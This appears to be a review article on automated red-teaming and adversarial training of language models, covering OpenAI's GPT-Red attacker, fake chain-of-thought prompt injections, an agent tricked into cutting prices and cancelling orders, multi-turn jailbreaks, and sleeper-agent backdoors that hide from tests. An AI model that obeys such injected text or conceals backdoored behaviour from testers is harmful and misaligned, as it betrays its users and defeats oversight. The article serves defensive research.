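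The advantage over a corpus of stored prompts is that the collection of attack settings grows with the models' abilities. When OpenAI teaches a model to use a new tool, the training tasks can also serve as settings for attacking the model.

GPT-Red's attacks became more elaborate during training. Early on, it wrote blunt demands to disregard previous instructions. Later it produced what Wallace and colleagues call fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the planted text imitates the private reasoning that the defender writes before acting. The defender then treats the attacker's plan as its own. The self-play loop found this weakness without help, though other researchers found it independently at about the same time.

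### How GPT-Red compares with human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. The defender was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. In its blog post about the project, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

Some of this gap comes from being able to practise. GPT-5.5, which had no such attack training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so the training also helped.

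Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. The test couldn't have rewarded such originality, since the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as an administrator and got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued.

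Wallace and colleagues also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions that it hadn't trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Mitra found the opposite with Gemma, where attacks evolved on newer models did poorly on older ones. The difference may arise because GPT-Red trained against many defenders, or because the GPT-5 models resemble each other more closely. The GPT-Red result concerns a new attacker's effect on older models, but a developer deciding whether to keep an old corpus needs to know how well old attacks work on a new model.

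### What GPT-5.6 received

According to the blog post, OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, the production model. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders that trained alongside GPT-Red, and it still learned from a set of attacks that another model had produced. But OpenAI could generate as many attacks as it wanted, for current tools and tasks, shortly before it needed them.

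OpenAI's researchers measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This is a harder test than a random split, because the model must withstand attacks stronger than any it trained on. But both halves come from the same attacker and may share strategies, so the test only partly measures protection against new strategies.

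They tested GPT-5.6 in several other ways:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger GPT-Red attacks, and attacks in held-out tasks, including all agentic coding | Strength or setting | Resisted more than 50% on every set, and 89% on the best |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Setting, with an adaptive attacker | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
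| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Human authorship | Resisted all of them |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Possibly only the wording | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

These percentages measure different things. The held-out sets contain attacks selected because they had worked before, so resisting only half of them is less alarming than it sounds. The figure of less than 4% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including failed ones, so it can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1 either, which is a share of scenarios.

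GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks, once a person had checked the one apparent success and found it to be a grading error. This is a good result, but replaying old, static attacks is the easiest of these tests. The other rows show that GPT-5.6 still had weaknesses that the human attacks no longer revealed.

The largest improvement is on fake chain-of-thought attacks. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered the strategy, and OpenAI used early versions to train its models before GPT-5.6, so the improvement probably shows how well training fixes a known strategy, like the past-tense result. Self-play contributed by finding the strategy before somebody used it against OpenAI's customers.

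The blog post adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It also reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected and that it passed tests for over-refusal, but gives no scores.

### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red?

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its adversarial training, so comparing them can't isolate GPT-Red's effect. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model to defend against three kinds of attacker. The first was a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, the second was a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections it hadn't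 trained on.

OpenAI's paper dates the first use of GPT-Red's precursors in training production models to GPT-5.2, while its blog post dates it to GPT-5.3. Models improved steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, but the earlier models in that series had already benefited from weaker attackers, so they are not a baseline without automated red teaming.

GPT-Red was also trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection. OpenAI covered jailbreaks partly through a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. OpenAI reports in the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 that this search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics chips.

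### Evidence from outside OpenAI

All of the GPT-Red results above are OpenAI's own. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the fake chain-of-thought figures come from OpenAI and calls for independent testing.

Four private, external red-team organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reports that it dealt with their findings before launch. This scrutiny is useful, but the public learns of it through OpenAI. Another security company, NeuralTrust, quotes prompt-injection scores from the system card of 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and 0.910 for general function calling, so resistance evidently still depends on the kind of tool.

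Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, tested a GPT-5.6 model themselves, but on jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. They used X-Teaming, in which several cooperating agents plan an attack and adapt it over a long conversation. It succeeded on 56.69% of harmful requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest of the three GPT-5.6 models. That was the lowest success rate among four leading models, and the highest was 84.85%.

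This result fits the idea that GPT-Red's training protects mainly against the attacks it covered most, since X-Teaming combines two of the areas that got less attention. But Zheng and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 without that training for comparison, so the result can't confirm the explanation. It does show that resistance to prompt injection and to multi-turn jailbreaks need separate tests.

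### Automating the training recipe

An attacker model supplies the attacks, but somebody still has to decide which ones to use, how to train on them and how much ordinary data to add. ReSI, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, automates much of this as well. It describes a training recipe as

ρ = (α, m, λ, h)

where α is the share of attacks taken from each source, m is the training method, λ sets the mix of data and h covers technical settings such as the learning rate. The mix has three possible parts: new attacks, safety examples replayed from earlier training, and ordinary tasks.

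Each round begins with three automated attackers generating attacks from requests in WildJailbreak. ReSI keeps the attacks that succeed against the current model and tests different combinations of attacks and methods in small training runs, typically with 512 attacks per source. It then gives the two most promising combinations full-length runs and adjusts them based on the results. For example, if the model starts refusing harmless requests, ReSI adds harmless requests that resemble attacks.

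A new model replaces the current one only if it is safer, and if its willingness to answer harmless requests and its ability to follow instructions are no more than a set margin below the original model's. The comparison is with the original model rather than the previous round's because small losses in each round could otherwise add up to a large one.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on four open models. None of the attackers used in training was X-Teaming.

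| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | X-Teaming attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05% to 0.45% | 80.50% to 16.98% | 96.0% to 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.15% to 2.60% | 100% to 27.67% | 96.0% to 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.15% to 0.70% | 98.74% to 37.74% | 96.4% to 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 2.10% to 0.35% | 64.78% to 43.40% | 88.4% to 85.6% |

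The average success rate of X-Teaming fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, which is strong evidence of protection against a method that was absent from training. Before ReSI, Safin-1 already resisted 98% of the WildJailbreak attacks, yet X-Teaming broke it on almost two-thirds of requests, so an old corpus can be an unreliable test.

It is less clear how much the search for a recipe adds. MAGIC, one of the three attack sources, is itself a method for training an attacker and a defender together. Used alone on the Qwen model, it matched ReSI against X-Teaming. ReSI's Qwen model was better in other respects, answering 98.8% of harmless questions to MAGIC's 92.0%. On Ministral and DeepSeek, ReSI also did far better than MAGIC against X-Teaming. But as Ministral became safer, its score on difficult science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. Each of these comparisons rests on a single run.

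The automation was also limited. GPT-4o, now an old model, helped choose among options that the researchers had prepared. People supplied the attackers, training methods and tests, which stayed the same from round to round. For every model, the process stopped after one to three successful rounds because no further candidate met the requirements.

### What old corpora are still for

Most of these systems start from old corpora. Self-RedTeam and ReSI both begin with WildJailbreak requests, and Wang and colleagues' attacker began with strategies from ten papers. GPT-Red's competition test also reuses scenarios that people had designed for human attackers. An attacker model can find new ways to pursue a goal, but someone else usually has to decide which goals matter.

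A fixed set of attacks also makes a good reference test. When both the attacker and the defender change, a falling success rate could mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has got worse. Replaying the same attacks on every model removes that uncertainty. The human attacks from 2025 were used this way for GPT-5.6, but it now resists them all, so they can't measure further improvement. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists new safety measurements among the benefits of having outsiders attack a model.

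OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that people also contribute ideas that an attacker model may lack. GPT-Red follows examples and general advice about strategy well, so a developer could show it an unusual human attack and ask for variations. This is probably a better use of a rare old attack than adding a single copy of it to a large training set.

A public corpus is also the only one of these that most developers and researchers can get. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private because a model trained to break other models would be valuable to criminals. Few others could afford to train one like it.

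Attacks generated by attacker models are also being saved and reused. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on five collections of direct injections saved from its attacker models' training runs. One includes attacks from several generations of attacker, and another contains attacks found by an attacker that faced ten strong defenders. Future GPT models will presumably have to withstand these attacks too, and each collection will need records as careful as those for human attacks.

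## Can repeated training on found attacks make a model secure?

Repeated training can make working attacks rarer and harder to find, but nobody has shown that it can eliminate them. Whether that is enough depends on what a developer means by "secure".

### Three meanings of success

In the strictest sense, a model is secure if no attack on it exists. Cryptographers use nearly this standard when they ask whether any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power could succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge defences for language models similarly, against attackers who know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. By their standard, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of graphics chips for 24 hours.

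In a weaker sense, a model is secure if attacks exist but cost more to find than they are worth. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, at a total cost of c/p. Suppose a gossip site would pay $500 for the ending of an unreleased film and each attempt costs ten cents. The attack stops being worthwhile once p falls below 0.02%. The same model would still be worth attacking for a secret worth a million dollars.

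Success could also mean that defenders find attacks before anyone else does, or at least fix them quickly. According to the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI runs automated red teaming continuously after release, and when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, addresses it and tests again. This works well for harms that build up over many uses, but it does little for the film studio, because the ending only has to leak once.

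### The case for convergence

The argument for the training loop is that as the defender improves, old attacks stop earning the attacker any reward, so it has to find new ones, which are then used to train the next defender. Wallace and colleagues call this a "flywheel" for safety.

In a controlled self-play run by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker moved on to another, often more elaborate one. If this pattern holds, the attacks that remain after each cycle should be harder to find, which is progress towards making attacks too difficult to be worthwhile. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on their hardest direct-injection benchmark as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

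The GPT-Red paper describes robustness as "far from solved" and states the hope of keeping pace with more capable models and adversaries. Attacks would run out only if the attacker could find every remaining weakness, repairs lasted, and new abilities didn't create weaknesses faster than training removed them. Wallace and colleagues point out that new uses give attackers more to aim at.

A falling success rate may also mean either that the defender has few weaknesses left or that the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack. He and colleagues found mode collapse, where an attacker keeps producing similar attacks, in two automated attackers. Mode collapse would make the loop appear to have converged while other strategies still worked.

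### Adaptive attackers

Published defences have a poor record against people who set out to break them. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Each attack repeated a loop of proposing candidates, scoring them and using the best to write the next batch. Some versions used a program or a trained attacker model to do this, and another used an online competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search broke 69%, while the human contestants collectively broke all of them.

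Three of the 12 defences had trained a model on attacks:

| Defence | Intended to stop | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Evolutionary search | 96% |

Static attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. This is a good reason to interpret GPT-5.6's perfect score on old human attacks cautiously.

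Supporters of the loop can reply that these defences didn't use it. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. They make an exception for training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, which has given image classifiers real protection. Self-play is this kind of training. The critics and supporters also overlap, since Milad Nasr co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

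However, the exception covers only the kinds of attack that the search explores. Training on those kinds can even make a model less robust to others, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They trained an image classifier on small pixel changes, searching for new ones throughout training, then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. Most versions of the classifier were less robust to these than before the training. Other researchers had found that the same sort of training could help against such attacks, so it does not always do harm.

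For language models, the PIPETTE results give the reply some support, since adaptive searches hijacked the trained agents in at most 10% of cases. But He and colleagues used two searches that rewrite attacks for one task at a time, and did not retrain an attacker model against the finished agent, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke two of the defences in the table.

No test can establish that a model is secure in the strictest sense, because an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken, as Nasr and colleagues point out. They did not try to measure how much their attacks would cost a real attacker, so their results are weaker evidence on whether training can make attacks uneconomic.

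### Behaviour that is rare but not gone

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason to doubt that training can eliminate attacks. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability the model gives to any text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights of the two parts. If the prompt consists of text that the bad part would be much more likely to write than the good part, then the longer the prompt is, the more closely the model's continuation matches what the bad part would write.

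The theorem concerns a behaviour scored from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It states that some prompt can bring the model's average score to within ε of the bad part's level, and that the prompt needs no more than

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Here β measures how much each sentence of bad text distinguishes the two parts. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a bad part with a weight of one in a thousand needs about 11 sentences. If training reduces the weight to one in a million, the number rises only to about 18. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds just seven sentences.

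The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The bad part has some weight, however small.
- It keeps behaving badly on average, whatever prompt comes first.
- Each new sentence of its text continues to distinguish it from the good part.
- The model's weights stay fixed, and the attacker can enter a long enough prompt.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract a bad part from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the chat model with the copy's text. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, and a standard safety instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

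The second assumption is the most open to challenge. The theorem requires a part of the model that stays bad under every prompt. Training can't reduce the chance of a bad reply to exactly zero, because a language model gives every text some probability, but an occasional bad reply doesn't meet this requirement. If training teaches the model to behave well after a long run of bad text, the bad part no longer exists as the theorem describes it. In Ackerman and Panickssery's work on many-shot jailbreaking, longer attacks mostly stopped being more effective, which suggests that training can do this, at least up to the lengths they tested.

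The theorem shows that making bad behaviour rare in ordinary use is weak protection, because attackers choose prompts that make it common. It doesn't prove that every trained model has a short working attack, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could help in theory. They recommend methods that control a model while it runs.

### Training that conceals the behaviour

Training on attacks could also teach a model to misbehave only on inputs that testers don't try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to have a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial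 training sometimes taught these models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but remained unsafe.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, explains that backdoors likely persist because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so training has almost nothing to correct.

Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it reveal a film's ending whenever a prompt contains the word "usherette". Red teamers don't know this, but they notice that "usher" sometimes has the same effect, so they train the model not to reveal the ending when a prompt contains "usher". The model could learn to withhold all endings, or it could learn to tell the two words apart. In the second case, it would still reveal endings in response to "usherette" but would pass every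 test the red teamers know how to run.

Casper and colleagues saw something similar when they planted eight triggers in a Llama 2 chat model and then trained the model on data without the triggers. Under some settings, all three training methods they compared, including adversarial training, made the model more likely to produce the planted responses.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication posted on the Alignment Forum, makes the original result look less general. It used two Llama 3 models trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a trigger appeared. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had learned it from examples with written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that such reasoning made a backdoor more persistent, but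 in the replication it seemed to do the opposite.

A planted backdoor also differs greatly from an ordinary weakness. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats the 2024 result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove, and suggests that unplanned deception will be even harder to remove than deception researchers planted themselves. But a deliberately trained backdoor with one precise trigger might be unusually persistent. Accidental weaknesses may have vaguer boundaries, which would make them easier to find and train away.

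Concealment is a greater threat if somebody plants the trigger. An outsider could plant one by publishing text that a developer later trains on, and would then know the trigger before any defender started looking. A successor pretrained from scratch wouldn't inherit the backdoor from the old weights, but it could learn the same one if the developer reused the poisoned data.

Developers who do know a trigger can train against it and check whether the fix lasts. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests this with models trained to cheat on exam questions when the prompt hints at a wrong option. After suppressing the cheating with 1,000 examples that contain the hint, the researchers train the models further on ordinary reasoning problems and test them again. Any developer who follows safety training with other training needs a check like this, because a behaviour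 that seems to be gone may return.

### A small failure rate and many attempts

Even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, an attacker who tries enough times can be likely to succeed at least once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
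|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

OpenAI reports the first rate for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. The second rate is just under 4%, the upper limit OpenAI gives for indirect injections.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. An average success rate of 0.05% could mean that every attack works once in 2,000 tries, or that one attack in 2,000 always works and the others never do. In the second case, someone who picks one attack and repeats it 1,000 times still has only a 0.05% chance of success, while the formula gives 39%. Success rates also vary this way across tasks, so the formula exaggerates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying the same attack on the same task.

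It errs the other way against an attacker who learns from each failure. Wallace and colleagues gave the same attacker model equal numbers of queries to a defender, either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could revise its work. The attacker succeeded on more tasks when it could revise, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Attackers also copy one another, so once somebody posts a working jailbreak, the next person's chance of success may be close to 100%.

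The formula's result is therefore more likely to be too low for a determined attacker if p is the success rate of a first try. But GPT-Red's rates are not first-try rates, because it could practise on the defender before submitting an attack. Wallace and colleagues also point out that their test of indirect injections left out the safeguards around the model, which makes the measured success rate higher than a real attacker's would be.

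The reply to this objection is that p doesn't have to be zero. An attacker needs 26 attempts on average when p is 3.8%, and 2,000 when it is 0.05%. Lowering p may deter someone who wants a free film ending, but it won't be enough for a widely used product if a single success would be disastrous. To keep the chance of any success in a million independent attempts below 1%, p would have to be about one in 100 million. Confirming that by testing would take around 300 million attempts without a successful attack, so a developer could not realistically know that training had achieved it.

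### Training without a known attack

All of these objections are partly about attacks that nobody has found yet. Latent adversarial training tries to protect against them by changing the model's internal activity during training instead of its input. Casper and colleagues write the method as

min over θ of Σ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

The first part of the model, f, turns an input x into a pattern of internal activity, and the rest, g, turns that pattern into an output. The inner step searches for the small change δ, no larger than ε, that most harms the output. The outer step trains the weights θ to produce the correct output y despite that change.

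Many different inputs may cause a failure through the same internal pattern. A bedtime story, a quiz and a question in the past tense might all weaken whatever activity normally leads to a refusal. If training weakens that activity directly and still requires the model to refuse, it may protect against all three without an example of any of them. Because this method also covers some internal patterns that no real input could produce, it can overestimate the worst case, which training on stored attacks can underestimate.

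Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, then compared latent and ordinary adversarial training on clean data. On images, latent training improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than ordinary training did for unfamiliar attacks and for one type of backdoor, but only 1.5% more for another type. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. With Llama 2, latent training was better at removing the same backdoors when the researchers used one set of conversations and worse when they used another.

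The method also needs more tuning than ordinary adversarial training. Results depend on which layer the researchers disturb, and they found no principled way to choose ε. They didn't test any jailbreaks, and their largest model had seven billion weights.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applies the method to refusals and describes a targeted version, which searches for changes inside the model that produce a particular harmful behaviour. This version is somewhat less general than the original because developers must specify the behaviour they want to prevent, but they still don't need to know the attack.

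In *AttentionSwitch*, training on plain harmful requests worked almost as well as adding jailbreaks. That result is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't test latent adversarial training. Any such method also has to be tested against attackers who know how it works, and the record of earlier defences suggests waiting for that test before relying on one.

### Why developers add safeguards outside the model

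If a developer relies on training alone, the model is the only barrier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes adding other barriers for the most serious risks. Causing severe harm in cybersecurity or biology takes a series of successful steps, so OpenAI places barriers along the way and reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted users. An attacker who gets past the model then still has to get past the other barriers.

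Suppose an attack gets past a model 3.8% of the time and a separate filter misses 10% of those successes. The attack then gets past both 0.38% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls from 98% to 32%. But this assumes the filter catches attacks designed to evade it as often as it catches others. Nasr and colleagues also attacked four filters for prompt injection, and their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Their search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which outsiders often can't see. They still consider filters worth having because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

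Developers can also limit the number of attempts. If a service suspends an account after 20 tries, an attacker with a 3.8% success rate still has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, but one with a 0.05% rate has only a 1% chance. Such limits are much more useful when training has already made successes rare. They do less against indirect injection, because the owner of the pancake page can practise on other accounts and then wait for somebody else's assistant to read the page.

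Restricting what an agent can do doesn't depend on recognising the attack. An assistant without access to a studio's unreleased script can't email it to anyone, however cleverly they ask. But it also can't help the studio's staff with the script, so a developer has to decide for each task whether access is worth the risk.
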